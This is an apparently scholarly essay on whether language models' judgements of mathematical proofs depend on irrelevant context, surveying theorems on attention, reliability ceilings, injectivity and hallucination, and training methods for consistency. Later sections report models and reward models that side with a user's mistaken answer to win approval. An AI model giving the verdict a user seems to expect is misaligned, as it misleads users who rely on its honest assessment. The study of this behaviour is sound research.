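A proof assistant keeps an explicit record of the current assumptions and what remains to be proved. In *Thinking Machines*, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) contrast this with the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer may encode the state of an argument implicitly, but it spreads the information over many tokens "without committing to a persistent deductive structure". They leave open whether these patterns are enough for real deduction.

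The arithmetic of a transformer gives this premise some support. In the standard mechanism, called attention, each layer updates the representation of token i with a weighted sum over the tokens in view:

yᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers that represents token j, V is a matrix learned in training, and the weights rᵢⱼ add up to 1. The network computes these weights with exponentials, which are never zero, so every token in view gets some weight, though the tokens in a remark about the weather may get very little.

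The objection is that training could produce a network that behaves as if its mathematics were shielded from context, even though an engineer could not point to a separate part that does the shielding. A computer rounds a small enough weight to zero, and even a nonzero weight may be too small to change the verdict.

A defender of the structural view can reply that the network has to infer from examples which text to ignore, and that the possible contexts vastly outnumber the examples in any training set. Tanswell and Berg's line 1,389 illustrates the difficulty, because no finite test can rule out every exception of that sort.

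But the example shows only that an exception is possible, which is true of anything learned from examples. Models correctly answer many sums they have never seen, so training must favour some of the rules that fit the data over others. Tanswell and Berg anticipate the charge that they are merely being sceptical. They answer that deviations are a realistic prospect with language models, because the models already respond in strange and arbitrary ways. Their evidence includes a 2023 study in which Bubeck and colleagues found that GPT-4's mathematical abilities "can depend on the context in a seemingly arbitrary way".

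This answer turns a point of logic into a claim about existing models. Elsewhere in the paper, Tanswell and Berg decline to argue from the present unreliability of language models because future developments could undermine such an argument. Their evidence of arbitrary behaviour has the same weakness. If later models stopped behaving arbitrarily, an exception at line 1,389 would still be conceivable, but there would be much less reason to expect one.

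### What training rewards

Premise 3 is most plausible for pretraining. Asperti and colleagues write that this stage teaches a model to simulate the reasoning patterns in human texts and is not designed to teach it to reason. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) similarly describe models as built to produce output that looks as much as possible like a correct human proof. They think this explains how a polished argument can contain a blunder such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

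When a prompt presupposes that a proof contains a mistake, the response that best fits human writing can be false. A model that responds by describing a mistake has predicted human writing well, even if the proof is sound.

But pretraining is only one stage of training. Asperti and colleagues also list the verifiable rewards that developers use later, under which a bad proof receives no reward, however good it looks. The premise is therefore false as a description of how developers now train models for mathematics.

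A defender could weaken the premise to say that no stage of training rewards a model for giving the same verdict regardless of irrelevant context. Later training starts from the pretrained model, and Asperti and colleagues describe the usual methods as shifting its distribution slightly towards better-rewarded text. The reward often comes only at the end of a long answer, so it gives little guidance about individual steps. The checks also score the model's own solutions, usually without any misleading remark in the prompt.

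The restated premise may well describe much of current practice, but developers chose what to reward and could change it. Consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without an irrelevant change to the prompt, would make the premise false. Defending the argument would then require showing that such training must fail, not just that developers have not tried it.

### What scaling adds

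Premise 4 alone does not settle whether scaling would raise or lower the flip rate of a model trained only to predict text. A better predictor should be even more likely to name a mistake after a prompt that presupposes one, which would strengthen the prompt's effect. But it would also be better at recognising sound proofs, and at predicting those writers who reply that they can find nothing wrong. Which tendency is stronger depends on the training text and the wording of the prompt.

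Results from the past few years count against any simple claim that scaling improves only the appearance of mathematics. Kontorovich recalls that in 2023 no AI system could earn a point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. By 2025 several claimed gold-medal scores, about half of them working purely in ordinary language. Fourteen months before Alpöge released his proof, Kontorovich still expected the Riemann Hypothesis to remain formidable for such systems. But Lean's check of that proof is the kind of certification he recommends.

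Kontorovich's calculation about long arguments does not establish an error rate that scaling cannot get below, either. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without error about 0.004 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 99.999 per cent of the time, that figure rises to about 99 per cent. Kontorovich accepts that scaling might bring this sort of improvement, and bases his argument on the errors that would remain.

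The same arithmetic applies to context dependence. Suppose that an irrelevant remark has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the model's judgement of each step, independently of the other steps. It would affect about 1 per cent of proofs with 1,000 steps and 63 per cent of proofs with 100,000 steps. As a model reads longer proofs, the rate per step must fall to keep the share of proofs affected constant. This is a reason to expect context dependence to persist in long proofs after it has disappeared from short exam questions, although the rate per step could still fall fast enough to prevent this.

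Some evidence fits the premise. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) tested 61 models on mathematical problems presented as scenarios. Among the open models, larger ones kept more of their accuracy, but scaling did not eliminate the failures. Further training by their developers improved some models on the original competition problems but not on the versions set in scenarios. However, each scenario contains the problem, so a model has to interpret the scenario and cannot ignore it. Failures that decrease with size but remain in the largest models tested are also what one would expect whether or not further scaling could remove them.

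A floor on context dependence would have to come from a mathematical result. Impossibility theorems about language models are the obvious candidates, but they may not cover the relevant case. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a ceiling on reliability that no increase in parameters, data or compute can raise. The result applies where the answer depends on information missing from the prompt, so it does not cover the validity of a fully stated proof.

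### Human referees

Mathematicians' verdicts also depend on context. Klowden and Tao observe that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with minimal checking but are very sceptical of surprising claims, even when the argument turns out to be correct line by line. Experienced readers also form an impression of a proof from what Klowden and Tao call its "smell" before checking the individual steps. These are practitioners' observations rather than experimental results.

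The research that Tanswell and Berg cite is mostly consistent with this. Some studies indicate that referees look at the overall idea of a proof instead of reading every line, and others indicate that referees often do not check correctness thoroughly. However, eye-tracking evidence suggests that mathematicians may read line by line.

An author's reputation can presumably influence a referee too, but it need not determine the referee's judgement. Kontorovich cites Yitang Zhang's 2014 paper on gaps between prime numbers as a case where experts could recognise a brilliant proof by an unknown mathematician.

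One could object that the structural argument proves too much. A human referee's verdict also depends on everything the referee has read and heard, and nobody has identified a part of the brain that judges proofs in isolation from expectations, yet we don't conclude that mathematics is unreliable. This objection doesn't challenge the premises about language models. If anything, it shows that the argument applies more widely, because any judge who cannot check every step has to rely partly on other signs.

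The comparison does weaken the inference that models are unfit for mathematics if their context dependence is structural. Referees' first impressions also depend on context, yet mathematicians have reached stable agreement with their help because they can insist that a disputed step be spelled out. Klowden and Tao give the example of Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for arithmetic, were inconsistent. The claim met with intense scepticism, but a subtle flaw in the argument settled the matter, and Nelson readily accepted the flaw when it was pointed out. Karagila's precise objections to ChatGPT had no such effect.

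Tanswell and Berg reject the comparison with people. Mathematicians share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely use concepts in deviant ways and are easily corrected when they do. Language models lack that background and can go wrong where no competent mathematician would. This is a good reason to trust a human referee more than a model with the same error rate, since we know better where to look for the human's mistakes. But it does not show that developers cannot train away the model's context dependence.

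The comparison also fits some kinds of context better than others. Reputation, surprise and style are some evidence of whether a proof is right, and so is a colleague's request to find the mistake in it. The invented words that changed models' answers to exam questions provide no evidence about the right answer. People get tired and distracted, but a referee presumably wouldn't reverse a verdict because a page of random syllables came with the manuscript.

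An editor who suspects that a referee was prejudiced can ask another who has not heard the first one's opinion. Opening a fresh chat, as Karagila did, also removes the earlier conversation, but the new verdict comes from the same weights. If those weights make the model misread a certain kind of step, the second chat may repeat the error, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

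## What the theorems about language models prove

Researchers have proved several limits on language models that could in principle support one of the three readings of "structural": a verdict computed from the whole context, a breaking context for every model, or a floor. Most of these researchers were studying other problems, so their assumptions matter.

### A ceiling on reliability

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Subhabrata Majumdar describes a task by three random quantities: X, everything the model sees; Y, the right answer; and C, anything relevant to the answer that X leaves out. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the answer is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known, and the difference between the two, I(X;Y), is the information that X carries about Y. The reliability ceiling is

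R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

Majumdar measures a model's reliability in the same way, with the model's output in place of X, and proves that this reliability cannot exceed R*. The model computes an internal representation from X, then computes its output from that representation and some random numbers unrelated to Y. This processing can lose information about Y but cannot add any, by a standard result called the data processing inequality. The proof does not depend on the model's size or design, so scaling cannot raise the limit.

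For mathematical verdicts, however, the ceiling R* is 1 if X contains a fully stated theorem, or a proof and the standard of rigour to apply. Only one verdict is then right, so H(Y|X) is zero. Majumdar lists formal proofs and arithmetic among such tasks. The ceiling is lower if the statement depends on a convention that X leaves out, but adding the convention to X raises it to 1 again.

It may be impossible for any model to reach a ceiling of 1, because the theorem concerns the information available and not the computation needed to extract it. For example, no program can decide the truth of every statement about the natural numbers, although each one is either true or false. Checking a formal proof is much easier, since a program can do it step by step.

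Judgements of interest have a lower ceiling. Suppose that people asked whether various theorems are interesting answer "yes" and "no" equally often overall, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. On each theorem, however, they split 70 to 30 one way or the other, according to tastes the model cannot see. Then

H(Y|X) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

and R* is about 0.12. A model that always gave the majority opinion would reach this ceiling. It would agree with a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time, and it could give the same verdict in every conversation. So a low ceiling limits how often a model can be right, but it does not make the model's verdicts unstable.

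A second theorem in the paper shows that extra text raises the ceiling unless the text is independent of the right answer given what the model already sees. Irrelevant context is independent in this sense, so it leaves the ceiling unchanged. The theorem places no lower bound on how much such context changes the model's output. The ceiling therefore supports none of the three readings where the verdict is about truth or validity. Where the verdict is about interest, the ceiling gives a reason for context to matter, because a remark that reveals the user's tastes can raise it.

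Majumdar also derives a formula for how a model's prediction error falls with size and training data, under assumptions about the statistics of the training tasks. The formula includes an "irreducible" term that scaling cannot remove, which is again H(Y|X). This term is positive for the wording of a proof, since the same proof can be written in many ways, but it is zero for a verdict that the problem determines, so it does not imply a minimum rate of wrong verdicts.

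### How far people agree on what is interesting

The 70 to 30 split is invented, but Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) gives some evidence on how much real judgements of interest vary. It studies which theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean. Contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists of important theorems, and the community names some. Gangloff trained a model to predict each kind of selection from features such as the length of the proof relative to the statement and the depth of the chain of earlier results the theorem depends on.

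Given a marked and an unmarked theorem from the same subfield, the model ranked the marked one higher 78 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The figure was 83 per cent for the listed and named theorems. A single set of weights for all three groups kept between 91 and 99 per cent of the advantage over guessing. Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions. Individual authors had stable preferences of their own about which results to state in a paper's introduction, but these were small compared with the preferences they shared.

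This suggests that interest depends less on private taste than one might expect. It does not mean that mathematicians agree about 91 per cent of theorems. The three selections hardly overlapped, and the features left much of each unexplained. Tastes that the features cannot express would look like noise in this analysis, so one cannot infer R* from these figures.

Gangloff also had the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rate the theorems. Given the proofs as well, it predicted the marked and named theorems about as well as the features did, and the listed ones better. It did less well at choosing between a theorem and close variants of it, such as weaker or more general versions. With trivial variants removed, it put the real theorem first in 45 per cent of groups, against 26 per cent for a random choice. The trained model reached 62 per cent, but only by using the text that came before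 the theorem in its file. The contributor had written that text to lead up to the chosen version, so surrounding text can be real evidence for this sort of judgement.

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 online participants with college-level mathematics to rate how interesting school competition problems were, from 0 to 100, and sampled 20 ratings of each problem from each of 12 models. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in the human averages. When the researchers split the participants in half, one half's ratings accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted the average human ratings about as well as people did.

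Most models did not reproduce the spread of opinion around the average. In a separate comparison, 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad used the whole scale when rating how much a quality such as elegance makes a problem interesting, while most models chose only one or two points on it in 50 attempts. The study used only 18 problems for the online ratings and included no research mathematicians, but its results fit the theory. The average opinion of many people can be predicted more accurately than the opinion of one, because individual tastes partly cancel out. The narrow range of the models' answers also shows that a model's verdict need not vary just because people disagree.

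### Errors that build up in long answers

The ceiling applies to an answer as a whole, but a model writes the answer token by token, and each mistake becomes context for the tokens that follow. Majumdar measures the distance between the model's output and the correct one, and counts the output as acceptable while that distance stays within some tolerance. Suppose that at every step the next token makes an acceptable output unacceptable with probability at least ε, and that later tokens never make it acceptable again. Then an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL). Smaller errors can lower this probability further by using up part of the tolerance.

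Like Kontorovich's calculation about long arguments, the theorem takes the error rate per step as given. It does not rule out reducing that rate by scaling, so it does not prove that long reasoning about a proof is bound to fail.

The assumption that errors are permanent is also doubtful for verdicts. A model can notice it has misread a line and correct itself before concluding, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did when it recalculated after a user's objection. It can also reach the right verdict through a faulty step. Majumdar allows for correction from outside, and proves that the degradation is slower when a verifier finds and repairs errors along the way.

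Another result in the paper gives a minimum failure rate without assuming anything about individual steps, but this bound is never positive for a choice between two verdicts. It can be positive only if the entropy H(Y) is greater than log₂(2N), where N is the largest number of right answers that a single output can match. Since N is at least 1, log₂(2N) is at least 1 bit, and the entropy of a choice between "valid" and "flawed" is at most 1 bit.

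### Whether small changes must have small effects

In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that seems to count against context dependence. It applies to transformers that process each token using only that token and earlier ones, as most current language models do. For any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, depending only on the model and ε, such that changing at most a fraction δ of a prompt's tokens, while keeping its length and last token the same, changes no next-token probability by more than ε.

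The theorem requires every operation in the network to be continuous, and the numbers that encode positions to stay bounded however long the prompt is. Many standard designs meet both conditions. Each attention weight, before the network rescales the weights to add up to 1, then lies between positive bounds m and M. Tokens that make up a fraction δ of the prompt can therefore receive at most a share δM/m of the total attention, and this limit shrinks to zero as δ does. The rest of the proof extends this argument through the layers. The start of the prompt is the difficult part, because a token there has few others to attend to and one change can matter a great deal. In a long prompt, however, this affects only a small fraction of positions.

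A real model can be continuous and still be sensitive to small changes, because the ratio M/m can be enormous. The weights are exponentials of scores. If the scores never differ by more than 5, the ratio is about 148, and one token among 100,000 can receive at most 0.15 per cent of the total weight. If they can differ by 20, the ratio is about 485 million, and the same token could receive more than 99.9 per cent. The δ that this argument guarantees would then be smaller than the change made by replacing a single token in any prompt of ordinary length. Pasten and colleagues prove that δ exists but do not calculate it for actual models, and they accept that it may be quite small.

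The theorem also compares prompts position by position. Replacing a few words with the same number of other words is therefore a small change, but inserting a remark at the start moves every later token and can count as a large one. This is consistent with the finding that ten made-up tokens before a question made gpt-5.4 less stable.

Where the theorem applies, it limits sensitivity to relevant changes as much as to irrelevant ones. Suppose a model is shown a long valid proof and a copy made invalid by one reversed sign, and immediately answers "valid" or "flawed" for each. Let p be the probability that it answers "valid" for the sound proof, and q the probability that it does so for the faulty copy. If the proof is long enough, p and q differ by at most ε. The probabilities of error are 1 − p and q, so their average is at least (1 − ε)/2, which is close to chance when ε is small. The theorem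 therefore sets a minimum error rate for proofs beyond some unknown length, but it does not set a minimum level of context dependence, because a model could satisfy the bound by calling both versions valid in every conversation.

Some models did behave this way in an experiment with short Python functions. Pasten and colleagues prepared 100 functions in two versions, one with a syntax error caused by changing a single token, and asked whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded differently to the two versions in 21 per cent of cases, while Phi-4 gave the same answer every time. Larger Gemma-3 models were more sensitive to the error than smaller ones. The theorem does not prove that these failures were inevitable, since the prompts may have been too short for it to apply.

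The paper's second theorem, on isolation, follows from the first. A model "eventually learns" an infinite sequence if, from some point on, it always gives the correct next symbol the highest probability, by some fixed margin. Each learned sequence has a zone around it in which the model learns no other sequence, except those that differ from it in only finitely many places. On a sequence in this zone, the model makes the same predictions as it would for the learned one, so it is wrong wherever the two differ. For example, no single model of this type can eventually learn both the all-zeros sequence and the sequence with a 1 at each prime position and 0 elsewhere, because primes become ever rarer.

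Isolation shows that every such model fails on some simple patterns, however large it is. This resembles the second reading of "structural", but the failures come from overlooking relevant symbols. The proof also assumes that the model answers after a fixed amount of computation, so it does not apply if the model can write reasoning that grows with the length of the prompt. Nor does it apply to some other ways of encoding positions or scaling attention.

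### Different inputs, different internal states

A transformer predicts the next token from a list of numbers it computes at the last token of the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if two prompts differ anywhere, these lists differ too, with probability one. A mapping that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

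The proof assumes a transformer built from real-analytic functions, which are a class of smooth functions, with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window. It also assumes that training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and takes finitely many steps of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, with step sizes between 0 and 1. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final states is then a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. They then show that each step of gradient descent keeps the distribution of weights continuous, so the probability of landing in that set stays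 zero throughout training. Since there are finitely many prompts, all of them have different final states with probability 1.

Real computers round numbers, so the proof does not strictly cover them. Nikolaou and colleagues note that rounding can be used to create collisions deliberately, but they found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models across large sets of prompts, even with internal values rounded to 8 bits. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), the networks are invertible only for inputs restricted to language, not for arbitrary numerical inputs.

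Injectivity makes the first reading of "structural" precise, because it means that an irrelevant remark always changes the model's internal state. But the change can be too small to alter the verdict.

Injectivity and continuity are therefore compatible. The theorem is also encouraging for proof checking, because the final state retains the whole proof as well as the remark. A wrong verdict is not caused by the network completely erasing the relevant line, though the line's effect on the final state may be too small for the network to use.

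### Combining facts

The difficulty that a single transformer layer has in combining two facts, such as who John's mother is and what she does for a living, can be given exact numbers. In the theorem of Peng and colleagues, a prompt describes two functions, each taking n possible inputs, and asks for the result of applying one after the other. The layer has H attention heads, each of which outputs d numbers at a precision of p bits. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, the layer cannot answer every question correctly. Averaged over all functions and questions, its error rate is at least

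(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

The proof treats the layer as a conversation between people who each know part of the prompt. Faye knows everyone's profession, Grace knows everyone's mother, and Xavier has to answer. Because attention is a weighted average, Faye's part of the prompt affects the result only through a few sums, which she could send to Xavier in H(d + 1)p bits. She does not know whose profession he needs, so she must describe all n of them, which takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, some sets of professions produce the same message, so Xavier cannot tell them apart.

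With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer can pass on 66,048 bits, and the limit takes effect at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, at least 17 per cent of answers would be wrong on average. Doubling the numbers per head raises the threshold to about 9,900. This is a lower bound on errors for a layer of fixed size, but a large enough layer avoids it for any given number of people. The proof also does not hold for networks with several layers, as the authors acknowledge, and practical models have many layers.

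Written reasoning helps because the model can write down that John's mother is Helen and then look up Helen's profession. The first fact is then in the context, so the layer doesn't have to find both at once. For long chains, however, Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer may need a number of written steps that grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)).

A third theorem covers any fixed number of layers, but depends on an unproved conjecture. A transformer that answers directly can do its computation with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the prompt's length. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems need more, including deciding whether permitted steps can lead from given starting points to a given goal. If they are right, no transformer can solve all sufficiently large cases of such a problem by answering directly.

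That problem is more like finding a proof than checking one. To check a written proof, a checker needs only to keep its place and test each step against the ones it relies on. None of these theorems is about irrelevant text. They show that some models cannot answer certain questions reliably, and an irrelevant remark might change a model's answer to such a question. But it need not, since a model could also make the same guess every time or consistently say that it cannot tell.

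### The claim that hallucination is unavoidable

Researchers call a model's plausible but false or unsupported statements hallucinations. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that they reflect a conflict between four goals for an answer. The model's components should report their information truthfully, the answer should express no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component should contribute, and the answer should be the best that the available knowledge allows. According to the theorems, under certain conditions no way of combining the components can achieve all four.

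In the first version, the components are like bidders in an auction, each with private knowledge. A known theorem about auctions implies that truthful and efficient bidding cannot also balance the books if the components compete over a fact they all hold. In the second version, the components give probabilities, and the books fail to balance when they disagree about the token that actually occurs. In both versions, the conflict disappears if the components do not compete or disagree, and Karpowicz says one has to check for it in each model and query. The theorems do not show that a model judging a proof must have this conflict, or that training could not remove it.

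The third version applies to a transformer whose components add their scores for each possible token. It needs no disagreement, because the combined answer always appears more confident than its parts justify. But the size of this excess depends on how one divides the network into parts. Suppose that the total scores for "valid" and "flawed" are 2 and 0, so that the probability of "valid" is about 88 per cent. If two components each contribute scores of 1 and 0, the gap between the sum of their log-losses and the log-loss of the combined answer is

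2 ln(e + 1) − ln(e² + 1) ≈ 0.50

If one component contributes 2 and 0 and the other contributes 0 and 0, the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model gives the same verdict with the same probability either way. Karpowicz accepts that the gap depends on the chosen accounting and that it cannot be used to determine whether an answer is unsupported.

The theorems also do not prove that any answer is false. A correct verdict can count as a violation if it carries too much confidence by this accounting. None of the three versions compares answers to the same question in two contexts, so they do not support calling context dependence "structural" in any sense. The paper also shows, more usefully for proofs, that whether an answer goes beyond what an agreed body of evidence entails depends only on the answer and the evidence, and that a program can check this under certain conditions. A formal proof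 checker does this with axioms as the evidence.

### What a floor would require

None of these theorems gives a positive lower bound on how often irrelevant text changes a verdict. No such bound could hold for every transformer, because a network can give "valid" such a high score that nothing in the prompt overturns it. That network would be useless as a checker, so a useful lower bound would have to apply to models that reach a given accuracy. For instance, a theorem might show that any model that judges 95 per cent of proofs correctly must change its verdict on at least 1 per cent of them when the context changes in a specified way.

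To prove that context dependence is structural for a class of models, one would have to show that no model in the class can find the proof in its prompt, check it line by line in writing, and disregard everything else. The theorems do not rule out such a model. The proof determines the right verdict, the model's internal state retains the proof, and writing out the steps lets the model spread the work over many steps. Pasten and colleagues point to earlier work showing that idealised transformers can carry out any computation if they may write as much reasoning as they need. Those results do not cover the standard form of attention with bounded position encodings, and Pasten and colleagues describe the question as open for that case.

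Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them, so the way models learn could still impose a floor. As Karpowicz recounts, Kalai and Vempala proved a result of this form in 2024: a model whose probabilities are well calibrated must invent facts at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. The result applies to facts such as birthdays, which nobody can deduce from other people's birthdays. It does not carry over directly to the validity of a proof, which follows from rules that also apply to proofs the model has never seen.

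Two other results in Karpowicz's survey show how much the second and third readings can differ. In 2024 Xu and colleagues proved that no language model can learn every computable function, so every model must hallucinate on some input. A year later Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough training data of sufficient quality can make hallucinations statistically negligible. Both can be true because the unavoidable errors may occur only on inputs that hardly ever arise. Context dependence could likewise be impossible to eliminate but very rare.

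## The argument that training can remove it

The validity of a fully stated proof does not depend on who asks or what else the conversation contains. A model that predicted validity perfectly would therefore give the same verdict in every context. People who expect training to remove context dependence can accept that a model computes its verdict from the whole context. They argue that developers decide what the model learns to do with that context by choosing what to reward.

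### Predicting text and predicting truth

Take a valid proof and a prompt that asks for the mistake in it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 80 per cent of the replies to such prompts in the training text name a mistake anyway, and the other 20 per cent say that the proof is fine. Pretraining lowers the model's log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. A model that gives "flawed" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of

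−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

A model that gives "flawed" a probability of only 0.01, because it has recognised the proof as valid, has an average loss of about 3.69. Pretraining therefore favours the model that goes along with the prompt, even if both are equally good at mathematics. If the developer instead scores the verdict against the truth, the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for the model that goes along with the prompt and −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for the other, so training favours the model that recognised the proof as valid.

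Log-loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies of what it predicts. The frequencies of different replies vary with the context, but the right verdict on whether a stated proof is valid has a frequency of 1 in every context. An ideal predictor of truth therefore has a D of zero between any two contexts, but only because it can always determine whether the proof is valid. Real models often cannot, and the prompt may then be useful evidence.

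### How skill weakens a misleading prompt

Suppose that 95 per cent of the proofs people send with the words "Find the mistake" really contain one. The request alone then makes a flaw 19 times as likely as not. The model also reads the proof, and what it finds there is L times as likely if the proof is valid as if it is flawed. L measures how strongly the model's own reading favours validity. By Bayes' rule the odds of a flaw are now 19 to L, so the probability of a flaw is

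19 / (19 + L)

The probability is 1 / (1 + L) after a neutral prompt that leaves the odds even. If the model states each verdict with the probability it assigns to it, D is the difference between the two probabilities.

| L | Probability of a flaw, neutral prompt | Probability of a flaw, "Find the mistake" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
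| 100 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

When a model that can barely read the proof improves, it becomes more context dependent, because its reading makes it confident after the neutral prompt before that reading is strong enough to outweigh the presupposing prompt. D peaks when L is about 4.4 and then falls. For large L, D is roughly 18/L, so a tenfold increase in L cuts it by about a factor of ten. Past the peak, greater skill reduces the effect of the prompt, but no finite L brings it to zero.

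The effect on the stated verdict can disappear sooner. If the model always states the more probable verdict, these two prompts produce different verdicts only when L is between 1 and 19. A more persuasive message could still change the verdict at a higher L. For example, a report from a checker that is almost never wrong might make a flaw 2,000 times as likely as not, which would outweigh an L of 1,000.

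Checking the proof more thoroughly can raise L. If a careful pass would find a real flaw half the time and never reports one in a valid proof, a pass that finds nothing is twice as likely when the proof is valid as when it is flawed. Ten independent passes that find nothing would then give an L of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Passes by the same model are not fully independent, so L would grow more slowly in practice.

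This example applies only to text that carries some evidence. A reader who followed Bayes' rule, however skilled, would ignore made-up words, so the example doesn't guarantee that the changes these words caused in gpt-5.4's exam answers will shrink as L rises.

### Models trained to please

The example also assumes that the model reports what it has concluded. A model trained on human approval may process a proof in a way that strongly favours validity and still answer "flawed", because raters have rewarded agreement. Suppose that it gives the verdict the user seems to expect in 30 per cent of conversations, whatever its reading of the proof, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. After "Find the mistake", the probability that it says "flawed" is

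0.3 + 0.7 × 19 / (19 + L)

The probability is 0.76 when L is 10 and 0.31 when L is 1,000, and it never falls below 0.3 however large L becomes. This minimum comes from what the model's developers rewarded and would change if they rewarded something else, so it doesn't apply to every model of this kind.

Training on human approval uses a reward model to predict raters' preferences, and this model can itself favour agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models switched from the right answer to a wrong one the user had suggested. On multiple-choice versions of school arithmetic problems, the rate ranged from 25.2 per cent for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 86.9 per cent for a DeBERTa model. A language model trained on such scores would learn to agree with mistaken users even if it could do the arithmetic.

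The researchers tried to correct this by finding a direction in the reward models' internal states that separates agreement from disagreement and removing it, but removing it did not reliably reduce the preference for agreement. On the arithmetic problems, the rate fell from 59.6 to 42.2 per cent for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B but rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

Developers can also reduce context dependence by pretraining larger models, rewarding correct verdicts, training for consistency, or letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Each method works by a different mechanism, and the argument depends on whether the improvement extends to kinds of context absent from training.

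### Larger-scale pretraining

Pretraining at a larger scale should raise L, but the model still learns to predict text, so it may also follow a prompt's presuppositions more closely.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared a small and a large model from each of two families, Llama (1 and 8 billion weights) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 8 billion). Sadrieh trained the models to follow instructions, then tested them on tasks and wordings that had not appeared in that training. Each test question came in 5 to 15 wordings with the same meaning. The 11 test sets covered tasks such as choosing the ending of a story or working out what a pronoun refers to, but no mathematics.

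The main measure was the variance of a model's score on a single question across the wordings. The best training methods reduced it to 0.06 in the small models and below 0.03 in the large ones. This difference may not be due to size, because Sadrieh adjusted all the weights of the small models but only a small set of added weights in the large ones. The experiment also started from models that had already finished pretraining, so it cannot isolate the effect of pretraining at a larger scale.

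On average, 54 per cent of the variability came from how particular wordings affected particular questions, rather than from some wordings being better or worse across all questions. Placing made-up words before exam questions had produced a similar pattern. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem just by finding the best wording.

Sadrieh traced part of the sensitivity to how training combines different wordings. For each weight, training computes a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering the weight would reduce the loss. In the small Llama model, the gradients from at least two wordings of the same question had opposite signs for 57 per cent of the weights. Averaging the gradients cancelled out about a fifth of their size.

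A method called Prompt-TIES avoids some of this cancellation. It discards the smallest gradients, finds the majority direction for each weight, and averages only the gradients that agree with it. Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved the variance in the two small models, even on unfamiliar tasks and wordings. The advantage disappeared in the large models. Sadrieh attributes this to their additional weights.

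More consistent answers were not always more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the small Llama model's answers had varied most under ordinary training. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of these questions, but for one of the four that answer was wrong.

### Rewards for correct verdicts

Rewarding correct verdicts trains the model for accuracy rather than for predicting text, but the developer also has to choose the prompts carefully. Suppose that 95 per cent of the training proofs that come with "Find the mistake" are flawed, and that the model's reading of a proof never shifts the odds that it is flawed by more than a factor of 4. The model then earns the most reward by always answering "flawed" to this request, which is correct 95 per cent of the time but wrong for every valid proof.

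If the developer attaches the request to equal numbers of valid and flawed proofs, following it earns no extra reward, and the model does best by judging the proof itself. A verifiable reward can therefore teach a model to follow the prompt or to ignore it, depending on how often the prompt is right during training.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, describe a related experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained models on prompts with hints that named the correct answer half the time. The models received a reward for a correct answer whether the hint was right or wrong. After training, they performed as well as before when the hint was right.

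Verifiable rewards usually apply to a model's own solutions, but Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to judge proofs. They report that models rewarded only for correct final answers often call invalid proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious. A solution can reach the correct final answer through an unsound argument, and many theorems have no final number to compare.

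The Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained a second model, the verifier, to describe the faults it found in a proof and give a score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the verifier's, provided that the reply had the required format.

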